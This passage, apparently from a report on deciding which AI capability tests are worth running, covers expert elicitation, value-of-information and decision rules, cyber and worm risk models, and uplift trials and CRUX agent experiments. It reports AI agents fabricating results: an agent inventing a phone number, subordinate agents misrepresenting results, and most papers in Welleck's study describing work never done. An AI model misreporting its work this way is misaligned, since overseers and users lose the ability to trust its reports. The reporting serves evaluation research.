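| Staff remove eggs that the parents have not abandoned | 4.4% | Swap eggs: 0.662 | 0.436 | 8% |

Swapping eggs meant replacing those in the nest with others closer to hatching. Less than 1% came from each of the three remaining explanations, which were that the birds were too young, lacked food in winter or on migration, or lacked food all year.

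The experts thought a shortage of food at the refuge was the second most likely explanation, but testing it was worth almost nothing. The manager was going to restore meadows anyway, and that was the right strategy if food was short. Disturbance by people had less than half the weight of the food shortage, but it accounted for nearly a third of the gain because restoring meadows would be a poor choice if disturbance was the cause. Question 3 is like the food shortage, because the developer would keep strict safeguards after either result.

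The refuge could also learn by trying a strategy and watching what happened. If staff could measure the results precisely, killing the flies would be the most informative strategy and would capture more than 60% of the value of perfect information. With noisier measurements, they would learn more by no longer removing eggs. They would learn little from restoring meadows, the best strategy on existing knowledge. Runge and colleagues therefore suggest trying the more informative strategies first and then switching to whichever the results favour.

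Some of the predictions behind these figures look strange. Even if black flies were the cause, the experts expected more young to fledge when staff stopped removing eggs than when they killed the flies. Runge and colleagues suspect that fatigue, leftover ambiguity or the averaging may be responsible, and say that another round of review would have helped. The ranking of the tests depends heavily on this prediction. If, with flies as the cause, leaving the eggs alone scored no better than killing the flies, at 0.425, testing the fly explanation would account for only about 22% of the gain, and testing disturbance by people would come first with about 54%. An organiser who uses this method should find the few predictions that put a test at the top and check them with the experts before spending money on that test.

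The study also left out the cost and duration of each strategy, and used the experts' average estimates without examining how much the experts disagreed. If the true cause was one of the 26 discarded explanations, or something nobody had thought of, the calculation could understate the value of learning more. In 2015, managers were still substantially uncertain about why the birds failed to breed.

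### Choosing without an agreed probability

The developer may not want to reduce the five answers to question 1 to a single figure. *Decision Theory*, a philosophical introduction, uses "ambiguity" for cases where a decision-maker is partly ignorant of the probabilities. One response is to use imprecise probabilities, keeping a set of probabilities and checking which option is best under each.

For question 1, the set might run from 0.02 to 0.40. Ordinary safeguards then have an expected loss of 2 to 40, so they could be better or worse than strict safeguards. The test could be worth from 0 to 6.30, so the developer can't tell whether to pay 2 for it. But a range is enough for question 3, because the test is worth 0 at every probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

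To choose within a range, the developer needs another rule. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available at every probability in the range, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. For question 1, with the cost of the test included:

| | Expected loss at 0.02 | Expected loss at 0.40 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 2.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
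| Strict safeguards | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Buy the test and follow its result | 3.5 | 13.8 | 3.8 |

The rule recommends the test because testing would never leave the developer far behind the best option. But its recommendation depends entirely on the most extreme experts' answers. If Ada raised her answer from 0.40 to 0.60, the largest regret from testing would be 9.2, and the rule would recommend strict safeguards without a test.

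A developer that used no probabilities would have to consider the whole range from 0 to 1. The largest regret from the original test would then be 20, compared with 10 for strict safeguards, so the developer would not buy the test for any of the three questions. If the test's sensitivity rose to 0.95 at the same cost, the largest regret from testing would fall to 6.5, and the developer would buy it for all three, including question 3, where the improved test is worth only 0.9 at the experts' mean. It would also buy the same test for a fourth capability that every expert considered a one-in-a-million possibility, as long as the losses were the same, and a developer that could imagine 50 such capabilities would have to pay for 50 tests. A worst-case rule can help choose between options once experts have narrowed the range, but it can't show which questions deserve a test.

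In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. For example, a die might have three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. At least one of the six faces has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who judged only by the visible faces would give a probability of 1/3.

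Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for a claim and, separately, how strong it is against. Whatever remains out of 1 is ignorance. Ada's 0.40 on question 1 could mean 0.40 for, 0.60 against and no ignorance. It could also mean 0.04 for, 0.06 against and 0.90 ignorance, since the ratio of for to against is the same. From the second answer, the organiser would learn that Ada has seen very little evidence either way, and that a good test might change her estimate a lot.

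Combining such answers is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each expert's confidence is unassigned because of ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their combined Plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both figures. Yager's rule, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

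Dempster's rule would be dangerous in the running example. Both experts' estimates are above the action threshold of 0.10, so each expert would choose strict safeguards, but the rule combines their estimates into 0.042, which would mean ordinary safeguards. The rule treats the experts as independent sources who have each found more evidence against the capability than for it, but experts on a capability panel have usually seen the same test results. For people who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which in this case is the geometric mean of the odds and gives 0.17.

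Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that statements about the strength of evidence deserve as much scepticism as probabilities do. The brief covers how to describe risks, not how to choose actions, so a developer that adopted it would still need a decision rule. The two extra questions take little effort to ask, and the answers are probably most useful for identifying which experts a test could persuade.

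### When the losses are in dispute

When advisers disagree about how bad the harm would be, the organiser can repeat the calculation with each person's figure. For question 1, at the mean of 0.132:

| Loss if the developer releases a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards | Action threshold | Choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | Ordinary | 1.24 |
| 50 | 0.20 | Ordinary | 3.36 |
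| 100 | 0.10 | Strict | 5.44 |
| 200 | 0.05 | Strict | 2.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Strict | 0 |

A more serious harm doesn't always make a test more valuable. When the loss is 1,000, the developer should choose strict safeguards even if the test finds nothing, because a remaining probability of 0.033 is too high to accept. The test is worth its cost of 2 for any loss between about 37 and 230. One adviser who puts the loss at 50 and another who puts it at 200 would choose different safeguards without the test, but both should want it run.

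A wider disagreement may require a better test. The two advisers from earlier both gave a probability of 0.05, but one put the loss at 100 and the other at 1,000. The original test is worth 2.65 to the first adviser and nothing to the second, because a negative result would leave a probability of 0.012, just above the second adviser's threshold of 0.01. Raising the sensitivity to 0.95 would make the test worth 3.3 to the first adviser and 6.1 to the second. After a negative result, both would then accept ordinary safeguards, even though they still disagreed about how bad the harm would be.

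## Finding the most valuable test inside a model of the risk

In the running example, the loss from releasing a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards is 100, and the last table uses figures from 30 to 1,000. Any such figure depends on guesses about how many people would misuse the model, how often they would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. If the organiser estimates these separately, they can choose a follow-up test that targets the guess that matters most to the decision.

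*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation quantifies how likely each route is and how severe the harm would be.

### From a test result to a yearly loss

For deliberate misuse, the expected harm in a year is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

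Suppose that, without AI, 200 attackers would each make two attempts a year, 5% of the attempts would succeed, and each success would cost $500,000. The expected harm would be $10 million a year. If an AI model raised the number of attackers to 300 and the chance of success to 10%, the expected harm would be $30 million, so the AI would add $20 million a year in expected harm.

The chance that an attack succeeds usually needs to be split further, into the chance of completing each step. If an attack has three essential steps, with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 once the earlier steps have succeeded, the overall chance is their product, 0.05. An AI that raised the last chance from 0.25 to 0.5 would double the expected harm. If a step already worked 90% of the time, making it completely reliable would increase the expected harm by only 11%.

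To connect a factor to a test, the organiser can ask the same kind of question as the malware workshop, such as how many attackers there would be if a certain benchmark task were the hardest one the AI could solve. The answers for several tasks form a scale, which the organiser can use to convert any new model's benchmark score into an estimated number of attackers.

The experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and multiplying only the best guesses is a mistake. Suppose an expert thinks that the damage per success is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $10 million. A common formula for the average of a lopsided range is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which gives about $2.4 million, so using only the best guess would leave out more than half of the expected damage.

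A Monte Carlo simulation uses the experts' full ranges to estimate the total. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times shows how probable each total is. Each repetition uses the same expert for every factor, because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing experts would lose that correlation.

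### SaferAI's nine models of cyber risk

SaferAI published a method of this kind in December 2025, along with its first large application. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method.
2. Split each scenario into factors.
3. Estimate the factors without AI, using past incidents and statistics.
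4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements such as benchmark scores that give indirect evidence about the factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different values of its indicator.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The first step can produce 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, reduced these to nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that had been common and that they expected AI to help with. They measured all harm in dollars.

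An outside expert, working without AI, reviewed each set of estimates. To test whether such reviews would catch errors, the team gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified and supported with false reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and three fairly obvious errors.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts about one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. Nine took part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them after a discussion under the IDEA protocol. SaferAI estimates that one such exercise costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, so it used simulated experts, five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios.

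The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1, whereas a guess about the number of criminals has no upper limit. But where the model multiplies its estimates together, a small gap between probabilities can change the total a great deal. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.10 multiplies the total by ten, while the same nine-point increase from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it by 10%.

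The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These differences affected the total, so the human experts sometimes expected an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. An organiser can't simply scale the simulated figures up, because when Lorenz and Fritz repeated this study with a different language model, it estimated the number of criminal groups to be far above the human median.

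In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, it appeared to reduce the harm, partly because the simulated experts sometimes replaced the original ranges, which had long tails of very large losses, with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowered the average even when they expected AI to make little difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the comparisons could help set priorities.

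### Two ways to pick what to study next

The methodology paper suggests spending assessment money where it would most change the uncertainty about the risk. Murray and colleagues offer two ways to decide where that is: find the factor whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the total, or find the disagreement between experts that most influences it. They expect the search for disagreements may at first point towards quantities.

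The two methods can give different answers. If every expert gives the same wide range for the damage, that estimate adds a lot of uncertainty but no disagreement. Disagreements can also cancel out. Suppose Ada expects 300 attackers with a 2% chance of success and Ben expects 60 with a 10% chance. If they agree about everything else, they expect the same total harm and can choose safeguards without first resolving their disagreement.

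To measure each factor's contribution to the uncertainty, the cyber study used Borgonovo's delta index. Let *f* be the distribution of the total, and let *f* given *x* be its distribution once the factor's value *x* is known. Then:

δ = ½ × the average, over the possible values of *x*, of the area between the two curves

The index is 0 if learning the factor would never change the distribution, and it can't exceed 1. Suppose the total is equally likely to be above or below $10 million, and learning the number of attackers would change those chances to either 80% and 20% or 20% and 80%. Either way, each chance moves by 0.3, so the differences add up to 0.6, and δ is half that, 0.3. This kind of index responds to any change in the shape of the distribution, including the chance of an extreme loss, not only to a change in its spread.

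Across the nine scenarios and three levels of AI ability, the four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, and learning the value of any one of them would have left much of it unresolved.

A single study is therefore unlikely to settle the total, which makes a test that bears on several factors more attractive. An uplift trial, for instance, could record how long each attempt took as well as whether it succeeded, which would also help to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make in a year. The evaluator could also check how much each benchmark's scores affect the estimates, since there is little point in running a benchmark again if the estimates would hardly change whatever the score. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench, perhaps because BountyBench is more relevant or perhaps because the chosen tasks covered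 a wider range of difficulty.

The finding that no factor dominated is somewhat uncertain. For eight of the scenarios, the ranges with AI came only from simulated experts, and a factor looks unimportant if its range is too narrow. The analysts also treated the benchmark scores as accurate, although testers may have failed to bring out an AI's full ability. The methodology paper predicts that this uncertainty, if included, would outweigh every other, because it would lead to underestimates in all the scenarios at once. If so, better capability elicitation could be more valuable than research on any of the four factors.

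### Uncertainty, testability and the decision

Even an input that clearly ranks first on the delta index might not be worth testing. Suppose strict safeguards cost $10 million a year and would prevent all the harm that an AI model adds. The experts' average estimates are 100 attackers, two attempts each, a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of success, and $2 million in damage per success. These estimates imply $20 million in added harm, so the developer should choose strict safeguards.

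For simplicity, each factor in the table has two possible values and is independent of the others. The last column shows the expected value of perfect information about each factor alone.

| Factor | Possible values, with their probabilities | Expected added harm once the value is known | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 80 (0.8) or 180 (0.2) | $16m or $36m | 0 |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.5 (0.5) or 2.5 (0.5) | $15m or $25m | 0 |
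| Increase in chance of success | 1 point (0.5) or 9 points (0.5) | $4m or $36m | $3m |
| Damage per success | $1.2m (0.9) or $9.2m (0.1) | $12m or $92m | 0 |

Damage creates the most uncertainty, contributing more than twice as much variance on its own as the chance of success does. But even the lower figure for damage would leave the added harm above $10 million, so the developer would keep strict safeguards. Only a lower chance of success could reduce the harm enough for ordinary safeguards.

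Checking one factor at a time can miss a useful combination. If the number of attackers and the damage both turned out to be low, the added harm would be $9.6 million, just under the cost of strict safeguards. Learning both is therefore worth about $0.3 million, although learning either alone is worth nothing.

In this example, the factor that could change the decision happens to be one that an uplift trial can measure. Other factors are different. The number of attackers depends on people's motives, which no test of an AI model can reveal. The damage depends on the victims, so insurance records might be more informative than a trial. Some trials are also impossible in practice. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which a leading state's hackers attack espionage targets.

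The organiser should therefore start with the factors that could change the decision, and drop those that no affordable study could measure. The size of each factor's uncertainty can then help rank the rest. If the most important factor depends on criminals' motives, the organiser should consider paying for a few interviews with investigators instead of another capability test.

### A study that found one bottleneck

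Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, used a much simpler risk model and identified a single capability to test. A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In their study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), they considered worms that damage data on many computers. They estimated that the two best-known examples, both from 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of economic damage.

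Halstead and Righetti concluded that the main bottleneck is developing an unusually powerful kind of exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Something close to an experiment occurred in April 2017, when a group leaked exploits of this kind that an American intelligence agency had developed. Both of the large worms appeared within two months. Most of the experts and forecasters in the study agreed that developing such an exploit is much harder than the other tasks involved.

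The risk model has three factors: whether attackers can launch such a worm, whether they are willing to, and how much damage it would do. Halstead and Righetti estimated the first two for each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the leading states. Multiplying them gives the probability *p* that a class attacks in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. With only two classes, at 10% and 20%, it would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be $2.8 billion. The calculation covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might lead to better defences or to imitators.

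They then supposed that a study had found that access to frontier AI allows 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such exploits in three months of full-time work. This ties the damage to a test someone could run, and settles how to interpret the result before anyone has seen it.

Halstead and Righetti's pilot survey had 21 respondents in the summer of 2025, 13 of them superforecasters, and 17 in a second wave that winter. The respondents estimated capability and willingness, and the researchers estimated the damage themselves. In the risk model, the hypothetical result added roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When asked directly for the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, the median expert gave 41% if the result held, 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster gave 15%, a threefold increase.

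Respondents agreed more about the size of the risk than about its causes. They differed a lot over the capabilities of mid-level attackers and over how willing states would be to launch a worm. Halstead and Righetti call these cruxes for future research. A capability test might help with the first but would provide no evidence on the second.

The study concludes that there is a prima facie case for AI companies to test for this capability and consider safeguards if it appears. A positive result would add billions to the expected damage, which strongly supports testing, but the test's value also depends on whether the developer knows how to respond. The median respondents thought that restricting access to the model, or giving defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

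The survey was small, its experts were people who were easy to recruit, and respondents could not discuss their answers with each other. Its forecasts also dated quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach the capability level assumed in the survey in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that these forecasts looked conservative, and that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, might already reach the assumed level.

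### Should the organiser just ask for the total?

In an online discussion in 2026, a critic of SaferAI's method suggested describing the AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them how much damage it would do. The experts can allow for effects that SaferAI's risk models, which multiply separate factors, leave out. For example, if AI doubles the chance of success, attacks become more profitable and the number of attackers might double too, which would quadruple the harm. Heavy losses might also lead companies to improve their defences, which would bring the harm back down.

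SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting up a question improved the estimates. It was less sure that the improvement remains when analysts multiply the answers together. It also argued that experts who give only a total may be imagining different scenarios, and that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Modelling the links between factors would require more estimates, which might also be poor.

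The critic was unconvinced by one of SaferAI's other arguments, that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every factor but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. The organiser then hides that dispute by choosing a formula that most of them might reject.

Direct questions have problems too. In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti asked the same people about the present risk in two ways. They first used respondents' probabilities of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage to calculate an expected loss, which was $2.4 billion a year for the median expert and just under $1 billion for the median superforecaster. When respondents instead spread their probabilities over different amounts of total annual damage, the medians were about $15 billion for experts and $10 billion for superforecasters. The second question covered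 all worms, including smaller ones, but Halstead and Righetti would expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage. They found the higher figures implausible because past damage averaged around $1 billion a year.

It is hard to choose tests without splitting the risk into factors, because a single total offers nothing to test. A few factors can be enough. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complicated ones when data are sparse, and their three factors were enough to identify a bottleneck. An organiser could use three or four factors and also ask each expert for the total. If the product of the factors is $20 million and an expert's total is $200 million, the organiser should ask what the formula leaves out. Whatever is missing may be a better subject for a test than anything in the formula. SaferAI also hopes to use both approaches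 and compare them.

Other objections apply to both approaches. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends numerical estimates where possible, but for some risks it considers the error bars unacceptably large and prefers scenarios without precise figures. An organiser can still use such a scenario to find a step that every route to the harm depends on, but can't calculate from it whether testing that step is worth the price.

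Rare disasters are also easy to underestimate. SaferAI acknowledges that its experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss and can leave out much of the danger from a few enormous attacks, which it recommends modelling separately. Its scenarios also lean towards attacks that were common in the past. Scientific American reports a laboratory demonstration of an AI-powered worm that can learn instead of relying on a single weakness. A risk model built around one fixed bottleneck could miss such a threat, and would then assign no value to testing for it.

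Nobody has checked SaferAI's estimates against real incidents, and doing so will be difficult because AI and crime are both changing quickly. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before an uplift trial begins. If the risk model implies that a given AI should raise the success rate from 5% to 10%, and the trial finds almost no increase, the analysts should revise the model before using it to choose the next test.

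## What happened when disputed capabilities were tested

Before a 2025 trial of AI tools for programmers, METR recorded forecasts of the tools' effect, and the forecasters got even its direction wrong. Forecasts can also be compared with results in virology and AI research, though less precisely.

### Experienced developers with AI tools

In early 2025, AI models scored well on coding benchmarks, and many programmers believed the tools saved them time. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

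| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| AI researchers, beforehand | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it but needed about 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. It is clearer that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because after months of using it in the trial they still believed it had made them faster.

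Chen, Rabanser and colleagues cite the trial in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* as a warning that what an agent can do in a laboratory may not carry over to people's work. But someone who had predicted a large benefit could accept the result for these 16 developers and still expect AI to benefit most programmers. The developers knew their code extremely well, so AI could help them less than it might help a newcomer. Only one had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and that person did work faster with AI.

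METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason, and those may have been the tasks where AI helped most.

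METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The pilot can't settle the original dispute, because nobody in it worked without AI. It also used a single task with a measurable goal, the sort AI models tend to be good at. But a developer that has already chosen safeguards for its last model mainly needs to know how much more the new one helps, which this design measures directly.

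### Novices in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting. Most expected models to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio checked and found that a model had probably done so by April 2025, before the forecasts were published.

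The experts should then have multiplied their estimates of the risk by five, according to their own conditional forecasts. Whether that increase would have been right depends on how much a model can help people in a laboratory. The trial with 153 novices tested this more directly. About four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the whole sequence of steps, compared with about five (6.6%) of those who had only the internet.

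The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible both with AI slightly hindering people and with it more than doubling their success rate, so anyone who had predicted a doubling could reasonably still hold that view.

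The main problem was that few people finished. If 6% succeed without AI, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. An organiser could estimate the success rate from a small pilot, then choose an easier stretch of the work or measure partial progress.

Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2 relied more on people's judgement of how much the model had helped. Zvi quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

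Given the developer trial's results, relying on the participants' own estimates of how much time they saved would be unwise. The graders' estimate supports theirs, but it is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher score would have crossed it. Unless Anthropic answers that before the next exercise, people can keep disagreeing about the model whatever the score.

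### An agent publishes a phone app

CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, started in 2026 with 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain why they wanted an alternative to benchmarks. Benchmark tasks must be precisely specified and automatically scored, and developers can train models on exactly that kind of task, so high scores may overstate what a model can do elsewhere. Low scores can understate it, for example when a website's bot check stops an agent that could have done the rest of the job.

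CRUX gives an AI agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, and runs them in the real world as far as possible. Its staff can help the agent past incidental obstacles, and they judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs. They look for capabilities that might soon be widespread, so that the people affected have time to prepare. They plan to run a new experiment every month or two.

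Other researchers had already thoroughly tested whether agents can write software, but it was less clear whether an agent could also handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and outside reviewers involved in releasing a finished program. For its first experiment, CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use a computer. The team did two dry runs first, and told the agent that it was being evaluated and what kinds of help it could ask for.

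The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find the login details it had been given, so a person had to step in, and it invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the real one. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

The experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Developing and submitting the app cost $25. Setting up the agent had taken another $50 and eight hours of staff time, but a spammer would have to do that only once and could then develop and submit 1,000 apps for $25,000. CRUX told Apple's security team four weeks before publishing the result, since an app store might need to prepare for a flood of submissions.

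This test suited its question, because one success was enough to show that an agent could get through the process. It couldn't show how often an agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that experiments run once or a few times are no use for comparing models.

### Can agents do open-ended AI research?

CRUX's second experiment concerned a much larger dispute. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. MINT's research digest *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes two of the claims about it. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its products, and treats the model's rising success on open-ended problems as progress towards self-improvement. The company Weco announced experimental evidence of self-improvement after an agent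 spent eight days rebuilding its own research software.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most of the evidence comes from tasks with a fixed score to improve. A researcher also has to choose which ideas to test and notice when an approach has failed. Some companies have submitted AI-written papers to conferences to show that AI can do this, but a company can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

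The team instead used what it calls a shadow evaluation. It took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 of model use each and further credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

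Before the runs, 12 coauthors gave their forecasts. They knew the set-up but not the research questions.

| Forecast | Coauthors' answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer rates the paper at least a weak accept | Median 30% | No: 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| The agent answers the question in a novel and defensible way, or impresses the reviewer | Median 60% | Debatable |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
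| It gets stuck in a loop of errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected this | No |
| It reports results selectively | 7 of 11 expected this | No significant evidence |
| The paper has obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected this | Yes |

The coauthors correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but greatly underestimated their engineering ability. The agents debugged rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and humans helped with only one software fault.

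The second forecast is hard to score. MINT counts it as correct because the agents produced minor findings that interested the reviewers, but the original question required more than that. The agents' surveys of earlier research impressed both reviewers, which might qualify, but neither agent substantively answered its research question.

Two coauthors had given a weak accept a probability of 10% or less, four had given it 40–60%, and one had given it 95%. The clear rejections count heavily against the 95% forecast but only slightly against the 40–60% forecasts. A rejection was 18 times as likely on a forecast of 10% as on a forecast of 95% (0.90/0.05), but only 2.25 times as likely as on a forecast of 60% (0.90/0.40).

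### Why the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to five weaknesses, including poor judgement about what makes research publishable and reliance on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, but the agents mostly just added caveats.

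The agents were also bad at abandoning a failing approach. The agent working on the accuracy detector rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours. It then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been asked for could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The other two weaknesses were in managing the project. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could check it at any time. They also lost track of their instructions. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

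The coauthors disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, and others to faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The cause matters for choosing the next test, because better control software might fix poor budgeting but probably wouldn't supply new ideas.

### Objections to the CRUX study

One objection is that OpenClaw held the model back. Before the agents started, the 12 coauthors were asked whether better control software would prevent a failure to reach even the moderate standard in the second row of the table. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no, so 11 of them already had a possible reason to discount a failure.

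The team therefore repeated the experiment on the accuracy detector with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, Codex. This agent found a better dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small, and it made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. A reader objected online that the study had tested OpenClaw as much as the model. The Codex run weakens that objection but doesn't settle it, because the team had spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw.

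The reviewers are another possible source of bias, because they knew that AI had written the papers and each had already answered the question in their own way. One reviewer, David Africa, commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. He said he wouldn't put this in a review, but it shows how hard it is to set one's own approach aside. Most of his formal criticisms, such as that the personality measure might be circular, don't depend on a preference for his own approach. A better check would be to give the papers to independent experts, along with some human papers of similar quality.

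Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in this debate. The core team, which includes people who doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, chose the papers, designed the test and interpreted the logs. Its members and helpers spent over a hundred hours on the logs. To limit bias, the team recruited coauthors with other views, published their disagreements and released most of the raw material. It also wants people who disagree with it to join the core team for future experiments.

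The study couldn't include the strongest models either. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and the team was still seeking fuller access.

Later tests have given similar results. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked scientists at American national laboratories for unpublished ideas that followed from their own papers, and for the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine frontier agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Owen and Bye, whose agents achieved 15% of a human method's improvement, also concluded that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

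Welleck's results differ from CRUX's on honesty. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. CRUX found five cases in which a subordinate agent had made up or misrepresented results, but the main agent, which had been told to check such work, caught them all. Even if the coauthors who expected dishonest reporting were wrong about CRUX's set-up, their prediction may hold for many others.

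### Asking the developer's own staff

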